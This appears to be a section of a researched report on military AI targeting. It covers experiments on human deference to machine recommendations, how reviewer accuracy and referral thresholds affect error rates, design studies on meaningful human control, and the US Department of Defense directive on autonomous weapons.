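In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the consequences feel more serious by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. Participants then flew 12 simulated drone missions. In each mission, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds apiece, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had.

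After participants answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its own assessment. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it disagreed with them at random in half of the missions. They then answered and rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile. They received no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

In the first experiment, 135 students at a US university met either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 Americans online saw the humanoid, a talking machine without a human shape, or the same machine with its verdicts shown in a text box.

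| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Decisions about firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

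When the robot disagreed, the online group's final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. Accuracy over all missions fell by only about half as much as the table shows, because the robot agreed in the other half of the missions and hardly anyone changed their answer then.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications with the humanoid and 65.1 per cent with just a text box. Their initial confidence mattered more. Students who stood by their answer after a disagreement had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who gave way had rated theirs at 49. When the robot agreed with an answer, confidence rose by about 16 points, although the agreement contained no information.

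The participants' reasoning was less foolish than the results suggest. Suppose a person is right with probability p, a machine with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about a question with two possible answers, the chance that the machine is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

A participant who thinks their own accuracy (p) is 0.55 and the machine's (q) is 0.8 should switch when the two disagree, because the machine then has a 77 per cent chance of being right. With the students' real accuracy of 0.72 and a robot that guesses, the chance is 28 per cent. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so their mistake was mostly in what they believed about the robot.

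Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real target identification and that they tested no military personnel. The task was a memory test in which participants could not look at the evidence again. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they do not show that people would have resisted a confident colleague any better.

### Cadets and soldiers

Participants in military samples have deferred less to the AI. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could find the answer by looking carefully, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Both groups reportedly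 rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials. AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The percentages therefore seem to cover nearly all such trials, including those in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. If so, the 45 per cent greatly overstates how often people rejected a useful correction, and the figure for automation bias is too low. In an analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, the rate of automation bias was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

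The cadets still did better on both measures, but it is unclear why. They had more experience with AI and had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, but the adjusted analysis took both into account. Their military training and the academy's selection of students may each have helped. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread.

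A much larger study points to aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system and 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

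That result seems to conflict with reports from Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. But the result and the reports could both be true, because a soldier may be wary of a machine in an experiment and still approve its targets quickly when a commander wants hundreds of them. Preferring an officer's information to a machine's also does not show that a soldier would notice when the machine was wrong.

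For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and others asked officer cadets in Australia to act as gunners protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. Each video clip showed a person holding a weapon or a harmless object, with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The 54 cadets who watched clear video made the right choice about whether to shoot in 78 per cent of clips, and another 27 who watched darkened, blurred video did so in 69 per cent. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group.

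Correct labels could have helped the cadets, who had trouble with one of the harmless objects, an oddly shaped camera. When a person in military clothing had a wrong label in the clear video, the statistical model's estimated chance of a right decision was 94 per cent if the object was a rifle and 32 per cent if it was the camera. Correcting the label made no difference to the estimate. Many cadets said they had stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which was reasonable because the experiment used as many wrong labels as right ones. The samples were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

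Another study, *Robots in the moral loop*, compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in a military setting. No participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly. But people may defer to a machine without noticing, and Holbrook's participants would probably also have given reasons for their answers.

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because their participants had different evidence to check the machine against. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, while the West Point cadets could compare a picture with a guide and the Australian participants could watch the person's hands. An analyst with a sharp image of a parked lorry is closer to the cadets' position, but one with only a label and a few pixels of a thermal image is closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

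### Why a reviewer is not an independent safeguard

The launcher survey described earlier produced an average of 47.5 correct alerts and 199 false ones. Suppose a reviewer who judges each image without seeing the machine's verdict catches 90 per cent of the false alerts. About 20 get through. If the same reviewer catches only 40 per cent after seeing the verdict, about 119 get through. For F false alerts and a catch rate of c,

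false alerts passed = F × (1 − c)

The value of c is easy to get wrong. Analysts who are right 90 per cent of the time on ordinary images will not necessarily catch 90 per cent of the machine's mistakes. Seeing the machine's identification may sway them, and the objects it mistakes for launchers may also be the ones that look most like launchers to people. Testers therefore have to measure c on the machine's own false alerts, with its identification on the screen.

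A rough model separates the effect of deference. If a reviewer accepts the machine's verdict without question on a share b of the false alerts, and otherwise catches a share c₀, then

c = c₀ × (1 − b)

A fall from 90 to 40 per cent corresponds to the reviewer deferring to the machine on 56 per cent of the false alerts. The table applies other deference rates from the experiments to the same survey, assuming that the reviewer approves every real launcher. The experiments involved different tasks, so the rows only illustrate how much the results depend on deference.

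| Share of false alerts on which the reviewer defers | False alerts passed, out of 199 | Share of approved alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 70% |
| 8%, as for the West Point cadets | 34 | 58% |
| 18%, as for the comparable civilians | 52 | 48% |
| 56%, as in the example | 119 | 28% |
| 67%, as for Holbrook's online group | 140 | 25% |

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 90 per cent of about 200 false alerts, about two get through. If each independently catches 40 per cent, about 72 get through. If both defer to the machine on the same images, the second reviewer catches nothing more.

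Aversion also causes errors, because a reviewer who distrusts the machine and rejects 40 per cent of its correct alerts discards 19 of the 47.5 launchers it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that people and AI working together often do worse than one of them alone. This supports removing the reviewer where the machine is clearly more accurate and its mistakes do little harm. In the launcher survey, however, only 19 per cent of unreviewed alerts are right, so even the reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones prevents 80 mistaken approvals.

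Reviewers cannot influence what the software leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one, from cases in which the software narrows the choices before the commander sees them. A more sceptical commander would avoid automation bias but could still miss a better option that the software never showed.

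### What helps, and how reliably

A reviewer who must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's has at least looked at the evidence. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice did more harm when participants saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterward.

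However, Holbrook's participants also answered first, and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Answering first does little good if the reviewer can change the answer without new evidence. Earlier work with the machine may also influence the first answer. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

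Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think before accepting an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that users often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Crews who have to process hundreds of alerts would have a strong reason to click through the forcing measures.

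Across five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A sentence saying that the software recognised a launcher by its long tube gives an analyst nothing new to check. A second photograph taken from the side could let the analyst confirm or reject the identification in seconds.

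In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in the software and trust in officers. *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. Whether the extra trust helps depends on how often the software is right. Research cited in *AI Watchdog* found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The studies reviewed in *Human-AI Complementarity* found that confidence scores are no more dependable.

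**Practice with failures.** *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which human-AI teams improved as the people learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI became no more accurate. But the Australian cadets learned only that the labels could be wrong, and many then distrusted the correct ones too. Training probably has to show people which conditions cause mistakes, such as snow or an overhead view, and include enough correct labels for them to learn when to rely on the software.

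**Accountability.** In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The effect depends on what people have to answer for. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who trusts their own judgment and is wrong may seem reckless, while one who followed the AI can claim to have used the best tool available. If an army punishes only the first commander, its officers have a reason to defer to the AI.

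### Can volunteers stand in for trained crews?

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The West Point results cast doubt on that, because cadets gave way to wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. The percentages from online volunteers may therefore be too high for soldiers who can do the task well.

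Experts are also susceptible, as the doctors who abandoned correct diagnoses show. Cadets also differ from experienced crews. Only 10 of the 81 Australians had ever operated a remote weapon. The median West Point cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, whereas a crew may watch a screen all night, under a commander who wants targets, with software it has used for months.

The experiments may also underestimate complacency, because they used advice that was wrong about half the time. Participants who could check the answers soon had reason to distrust the advice. A crew whose software makes one mistake in a thousand identifications may go weeks without seeing a mistake. To find out how many of those rare mistakes crews catch, researchers would have to follow the same crews for weeks and insert occasional errors without warning.

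## Design studies on keeping people in control

A person watching a screen may not catch a machine's mistakes, so designers need a test of whether that person is really in control. Two philosophers proposed one in 2018. Researchers in the Netherlands, at the United Nations and in the US Army have studied how to divide work between people and machines, what to show on the screen, and how much weight to give a person's answer.

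### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners were demanding "meaningful human control" over weapons before anyone had defined it precisely enough for engineers to use. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from philosophical work on free will.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition "tracking". The people and machines together must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If children at a target are a reason not to attack, the system must detect children when they are present, not report them when they are absent, and change its behaviour accordingly. A good test record does not prove that a system meets this condition. They give the example of a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. It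 labelled its test photographs correctly, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. If programmers know the software's limits but leave them for commanders to worry about, and commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software, neither group meets the condition. This creates a responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow described.

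The gun vehicle from the first section shows how the test works. It fires by itself at armoured vehicles on 200 metres of closed road for an hour, and an operator can stop it. The commander has reasons to destroy tanks and to spare civilians and surrendering crews. The detector may be poor at recognising civilians, but the patrol and the roadblock keep them away. This can satisfy the tracking condition, because designers may change the surroundings instead of the machine, as a city might give self-driving cars their own lanes. But the gun will stop for a surrendering crew only if an operator notices the surrender in time and intervenes.

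Suppose an engineer knows that the detector mistakes snow-covered lorries for armoured vehicles, but nobody has told the commander. The commander's signature on the order does not satisfy the tracing condition. A one-page warning might satisfy it, because the commander could then avoid using the gun in snow.

The criterion does not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, and is guilty partly because of that control. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the concept that needs resolving before designers can apply it.

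Some scholars insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think that proper targeting procedures before launch are enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control well before an attack, but doubt that procedures help a commander who cannot judge the software. In their view, the robots of 2018 would not have been under meaningful control if they had started attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings.

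### Dividing the work: the Dutch study

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch research institute, describe a design process for meaningful human control. Their rule is that people make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made.

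They admit that the boundary between carrying out an order and interpreting it is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out its crew's decision. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound follows a less precise instruction, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has even more freedom. Experts have to judge at what point the machine is interpreting the order.

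People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about what will happen than people who decide on the spot, who may have only seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe several "team design patterns", reusable ways of dividing the work, and illustrate some of them with a surveillance drone that may intrude on civilians' privacy by flying low. The table applies five patterns to that drone and adds the main weakness of each.

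| Pattern | What happens with the drone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides beforehand | The drone obeys a rule against flying low over civilians | The rule may not fit the situation |
| A person watches and takes over | The operator sees civilians and chooses the height | The operator may be inattentive or too late |
| A person decides beforehand and again at the last moment | The operator confirms or changes the earlier rule | It needs a working link as well as attention |
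| Software spots the moral problem and calls a person | The drone detects civilians and hands over | Nobody hears about civilians the software misses |
| Software makes the moral decision | The drone chooses its height from a model of human values | The model may only imitate moral judgment |

They also suggest restricting a machine to conditions in which its behaviour is morally acceptable. The naval gun Goalkeeper, for example, fires automatically only in open water against fast incoming missiles. For some machines no such conditions exist, so the restriction amounts to a ban.

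To try out their methods, the researchers invented a United Nations mission in a country called Maresland, where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. Teams of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots had to rescue victims or secretly look for the perpetrators. The robots carried cameras, heat sensors and microphones but no weapons, and had abilities the researchers expected real robots to have in about eight years. Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. A week later they returned for a workshop on the values at stake.

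The soldiers wanted control, but some did not want to approve many of the robots' actions one by one. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, and they found it hard to tell whether a robot in view was hostile. The researchers added requirements to limit communication and to show each robot's location and activity. These requirements can conflict, since constant reports about five robots would distract three soldiers.

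The workshop raised problems that a study of the software alone would probably have missed. A camera 70 centimetres above the ground may not show a victim whom a standing soldier would see. An enemy who spots the robot knows that troops are coming. The soldiers expected to build trust slowly and lose it quickly, and one wanted care always to come before speed.

A trial with eight soldiers and imaginary robots can help identify requirements, but it cannot show that a design works. The trial did not compare the design with another. It measured how much control the soldiers felt they had, but a soldier may feel in control of a robot that is about to make a mistake. The researchers also suggest measuring whether people had the knowledge and time to decide well, and whether they later considered the team's decisions ethical.

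Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that there is no "silver bullet" for keeping people in control, because control depends on the relation between people, machine and situation. An operator who can supervise one robot in an empty field may be unable to supervise five in a block of flats, even with identical software. The researchers compare the subject to safety research, which gradually produced training programmes, standards, laws and safety officers instead of one device that prevents accidents.

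### What an interface can do

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) is a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) study of the screens and controls through which people operate autonomous weapons. It draws on interviews with specialists and on research into cars and aircraft. An operator needs to observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. The Dutch soldiers who lost sight of their robot could not observe what it was doing, so a stop button would have been little use to them.

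Designers often simplify displays to help the people using them, but a simple display may only hide a complicated situation. Puscas cites the USS Vincennes, where a bad display gave the crew the false impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues use the same disaster as an example of people rejecting a correct identification. Both explanations are possible, because a crew that misreads one part of a display has a reason to disbelieve another.

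Better design starts from the operator's task. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera," pointing it where they needed to look while software handled the aircraft's roll and pitch. This is a good use of automation because it reduces the operators' work and still lets them see the evidence for themselves.

Keeping people attentive is harder when the software does nearly everything. Puscas reports proposals to make operators search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, and to prompt them to check the system. Mica Endsley, one of the experts she interviewed, thinks the solution is to give operators meaningful tasks. Locating nearby civilians on the live picture is useful work for a gunner. A gunner who has to press a button every five minutes to prove they are awake will soon do it without looking.

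### The person as a special kind of sensor

*The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018), by US Army researchers, proposes "privileging" information from people and machines according to their abilities, the task and the goal. The proposal is based on the fact that people's performance varies. An analyst may be excellent at nine in the morning and poor at three the next morning, yet most systems treat each button press as equally reliable.

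*Taming the Torrent* (Perconti and Morris, 2016), a set of slides from the US Army Research Laboratory, includes a diagram of a framework in which an expert, a novice and three computer-vision programs look for targets in the same images. The framework estimates how well each is performing and combines their answers. Another diagram adds sensors that monitor the operator, and privileges that depend on the consequences of a mistake.

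A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how weighting works. Suppose source i is right with probability pᵢ, the sources make independent mistakes, and targets are as common as other objects. Let sᵢ be +1 if the source reports a target and −1 if it does not. The logarithm of the odds that the object is a target is then

L = Σᵢ sᵢ · ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.2, and a detector that is right 80 per cent of the time has a weight of 1.4. If one detector reports a target and the expert disagrees, the chance of a target is 31 per cent. If the expert is tired and right only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of a target rises to 63 per cent, so the combined result favours the detector's report.

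Three such detectors would outweigh even the alert expert, giving an 88 per cent chance of a target. If the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the correct figure may be closer to 31 per cent, so the weights must also account for shared errors.

Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, tested a related method that also allows a source to be undecided. People watched office photographs at five a second and pressed a button when they saw a target such as a chair, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Four computer-vision programs searched the same photographs. Together, the programs scored 0.309 out of 1 for average precision, which rewards finding objects without false alarms. Adding the button presses and the best of three brain-signal classifiers raised the average over five people to 0.324, but adding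 all three classifiers lowered it to 0.303. More sources can make the result worse if the method gives a poor one too much weight. The vision programs are long out of date and the targets were not military, but the problem of how to weight the sources remains.

*New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), an announcement from the Army laboratory, reports that the framework significantly improved joint performance in simulations. In it, Amar Marathe describes the person as "a special class of sensor" rather than someone who always has the final word. The obvious objection is that this reduces a decision-maker to an input. The announcement also says that the person remains the central authority, which is hard to reconcile with Marathe's description if the system can overrule that person.

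The objection is weak when people are identifying objects. An analyst who calls a shape a launcher is supplying evidence, and testers can measure how often analysts are right. Weighting that evidence is no more insulting than asking a colleague for a second opinion. It would also be odd to give a novice's judgment at the end of a night shift the same weight as a rested expert's.

It is much stronger when the question is whether to attack. A commander may hold fire because a strike would anger an ally, or out of mercy for a soldier washing at a stream. That refusal is a political or moral judgement, not a measurement with a 70 per cent chance of being correct. A system that overrode it would fail to track the relevant human reasons, and it would be hard to say who had decided to attack.

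Designers could therefore treat an operator's approval and refusal differently. If the operator approves a target but the other evidence conflicts with that decision, the system can delay the shot and prompt another look. If the operator refuses, the gun holds fire regardless of the combined score. This approach is less suitable for missile defence, where refusing to fire can also kill people, and for the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which has to overrule the pilot to work.

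### Evidence, uncertainty and unfamiliar input

To check a label, an operator needs to see the original picture beside it, with the object large enough to identify and its surroundings visible. Suppose an infrared camera is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 10 degrees. At 1,500 metres, a lorry three metres wide fills only about seven pixels, too few for anyone to confirm what it is. At 300 metres it fills about 37. If operators have to check labels at long range, designers must give them a longer lens, a second sensor or the option to wait.

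The screen also has to show uncertainty in a form that people can use. Puscas criticises displays that report an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks what the remaining 13 per cent means. The screen should show the alternative labels, because it matters whether the next most likely one is "armoured personnel carrier" or "school bus". It should also show how often similar alerts have been right in similar conditions. In the launcher survey, that figure was 19 per cent before the weather changed, however high the individual scores were.

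The system needs a separate warning for unfamiliar images, because scores can stay high on them. Engineers could extend Shaya's check of viewing angles to seasons and distances. But if the warning goes off every winter morning, operators will learn to ignore it.

### When to refer a decision to a person

Software can also withhold its label and refer the image to someone. The simplest rule for a top score s and a threshold τ is

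if s ≥ τ, accept the label

if s < τ, refer the image to a person

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 vehicles and its scores are calibrated. The scores average 0.98 for 600 of the vehicles, 0.90 for 200, 0.70 for 120 and 0.50 for 80. If it refers no images to a person, it makes 12 + 20 + 36 + 40 = 108 errors. The table shows the effect of setting the referral threshold between these groups when the person is right about either 90 or 75 per cent of the referred images.

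| Threshold | Images referred | Errors left in accepted labels | All errors, person 90% right | All errors, person 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 68 | 76 | 88 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 32 | 52 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 12 | 52 | 112 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 doubles the person's work and prevents no errors, even if the person is right 90 per cent of the time, because the software is just as accurate as that person on the additional images. With the weaker reviewer, referring 400 images produces more errors than referring none, so a threshold that looks cautious can make a system less accurate.

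The best threshold also depends on costs. Let C be the cost of a wrong label, R the cost of a referral and h the person's error rate. Referral is worthwhile if (1 − s)C is greater than R + hC, so the threshold should be

τ = 1 − h − R/C

If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as a referral, the referral threshold is 0.85 for a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time and 0.70 for one who is wrong 25 per cent of the time. A fuller version would treat calling a bus a tank as a worse error than calling a tank a bus.

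Marathe and colleagues simulated a similar rule. Their classifier used viewers' brain signals to find targets in a rapid stream of images, and a person labelled the least certain 20 per cent of images more slowly. This reduced target-detection error by 36 per cent, assuming the person made no mistakes. In the table, a person who made no mistakes would remove 70 per cent of the errors by checking the same share of images, so the benefit depends heavily on how well low scores identify the mistakes.

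The simulation also showed that referral fails for rare lookalikes. The classifier mistook nearly 39 per cent of them for targets, and the error rate for lookalikes stayed high even among its most confident answers. To reduce that rate to 20 per cent, a person had to label about 30 per cent of all the pictures. On a battlefield, the lookalikes could be civilian lorries of a model that the army also drives. For attacks on targets with such lookalikes, a person should check every label, whatever its confidence score.

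### Time, silence and stopping

Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system that never gave them a real chance to intervene. Designers can avoid this by calculating the decision time before they promise human control. If the detector recognises an approaching vehicle at distance D, the gunner must decide by distance d, the vehicle moves at speed v, and the machine and its link take t seconds, the gunner has

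(D − d) / v − t

The commander has 55 seconds to decide if the system recognises a target at 1,500 metres, the decision is due by 600 metres, the closing speed is 15 metres a second and the delay is 5 seconds. If snow cuts recognition to 800 metres, the commander has about 8 seconds. A better sensor can therefore improve human control more than a better button. If the time is too short, the commander has to make more decisions beforehand and set narrower limits, or not use the gun there.

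The system also needs a safe default for when no operator responds. A gun on a road should hold fire. A supply robot that loses its link can usually stop, but stopping under fire is a poor default if it is carrying a wounded soldier. No default is harmless against incoming missiles, so a commander has to choose one in advance for each type of target.

Limits on area and duration should not depend on the operator or the detector's labels. A clock can disarm the gun after an hour even if every label is wrong. A boundary needs a reliable position, which jamming may block, so losing the position should count as leaving the area. The X-62A's safety trips similarly enforced physical limits independently of the learned software.

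A stop command must reach the machine in time to work. A drone flying at 100 miles an hour covers about 134 metres during a three-second link delay, so pressing the stop button less than three seconds before impact has no effect. The screen should show when it is too late to stop the drone. Testers should also try the button with a weak link and with the main software frozen, and should check what the machine does after it receives the command, since a drone that loses power can still fall on someone.

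### Records, training and joint tests

Records make it possible to trace a decision afterwards. They should include the original sensor data, the software version, the labels and scores, what the operator saw and did, and when. They should also list known weaknesses and name the person who accepted them. A drone that explodes on its target has to transmit its record first. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab did record the change, but a record can help prevent a mistake only if it reaches the people who decide.

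Puscas argues that training should show operators where a system is most vulnerable and how its behaviour changes between environments. An army can keep that knowledge up to date by freezing the software during a mission and briefing crews on each update. Drivers face a related danger when they overestimate what a partly automated car can do. Puscas cites research that found crashes at this stage, between partial and high automation.

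Finally, testers have to try the people and the machine together. Smith and Schnell did so in flight in 2026, measuring pilots' performance, trust and workload. The 2025 review of human-AI teams found that people and software often do worse together than one of them alone, which suggests also comparing the crew alone, the software alone and both together on the same cases. A design has not helped if the crew does better without it, even if the two together do better than the software alone.

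Such tests need about 680 independent judgments in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Repeated judgments by the same few soldiers count for less, and armies would have to test again after a major software update. Engineers who retrain a detector overnight, as Maven's did in 2022, can rerun its image tests by morning, but they cannot put enough crews through a new trial in that time.

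## American and British rules on human judgment

The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement". Officials in both countries decide for each weapon how much a person has to do, and neither country requires a person to approve every shot a weapon fires. The American requirement comes with a detailed procedure for testing and approving weapons, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026. Britain relies more on ethical principles that apply to all military AI.

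### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does rather than how advanced the software is. The examples in the table come from earlier sections.

| Category | What the weapon does | Example |
|---|---|---|
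| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A drone that a pilot locks onto a lorry |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end the engagement | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Selects and engages targets by itself after activation | The Russian V2U, if nobody can contact it |

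The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but every tank of a certain model does not. A missile sent after a column that a pilot has seen is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to a valley to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous.

A weapon's category can also depend on how the crew uses it. Some homing missiles lock onto a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. If a crew fired the same missile, with the same software, into a crowded area, the missile would in effect select the target.

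The definitions cover both rule-based weapons and those that use machine learning. Software that uses AI must also meet the Pentagon's five ethical principles, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a decision-support system such as Maven, even when Maven recommends a building for attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a wider definition. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favors updating the existing definitions.

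### Why judgment is not control of each attack

In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level of human judgment could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. Kelley Sayler's *Defense Primer* for the Congressional Research Service explains that the policy requires people to be broadly involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require them to control it manually. For example, a person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself.

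A good argument for this wording is that a commander who sets narrow limits beforehand may exercise more judgment than an operator who approves each shot in seconds.

A judgment made when a weapon is activated cannot take account of a crew that surrenders later. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum, so two officials could disagree about whether a weapon needs a supervisor and both cite the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns and said it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

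### Tests, screens and switches

The directive's more concrete requirements concern engineering. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and must look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon has to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

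Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a machine-learning system with new data. Because retraining can cause new mistakes, the directive requires further tests after a change to check that critical safety features have not been weakened. The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes in the weapon's surroundings that make more testing necessary.

The directive sets no acceptable error rate. Testing should provide "sufficient confidence", and minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. Officials could therefore disagree on whether a detector may mistake one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target or only one in 1,000. Demonstrating the lower rate takes about ten times as many test objects.

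The operator's screen must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. This is relevant to Patriot's 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18 because, if Hawley's account is right, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not expect the system to fire by itself. The services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment.

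Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the "governable" principle requires that AI can be disengaged or deactivated if it behaves in unintended ways. But only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let someone end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a supervisor. It also drops the 2012 rule that barred a semi-autonomous weapon from choosing new targets after losing its communications link. A weapon designed to do that would now count as autonomous, so senior officials would normally have to approve it.

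In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten AI projects, including weapons and surveillance tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

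Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are also not enough to show how common the problem is. But the office that helps staff apply the guidance had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds. The directive gives that office much of the responsibility for checking autonomous weapons.

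### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the services field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

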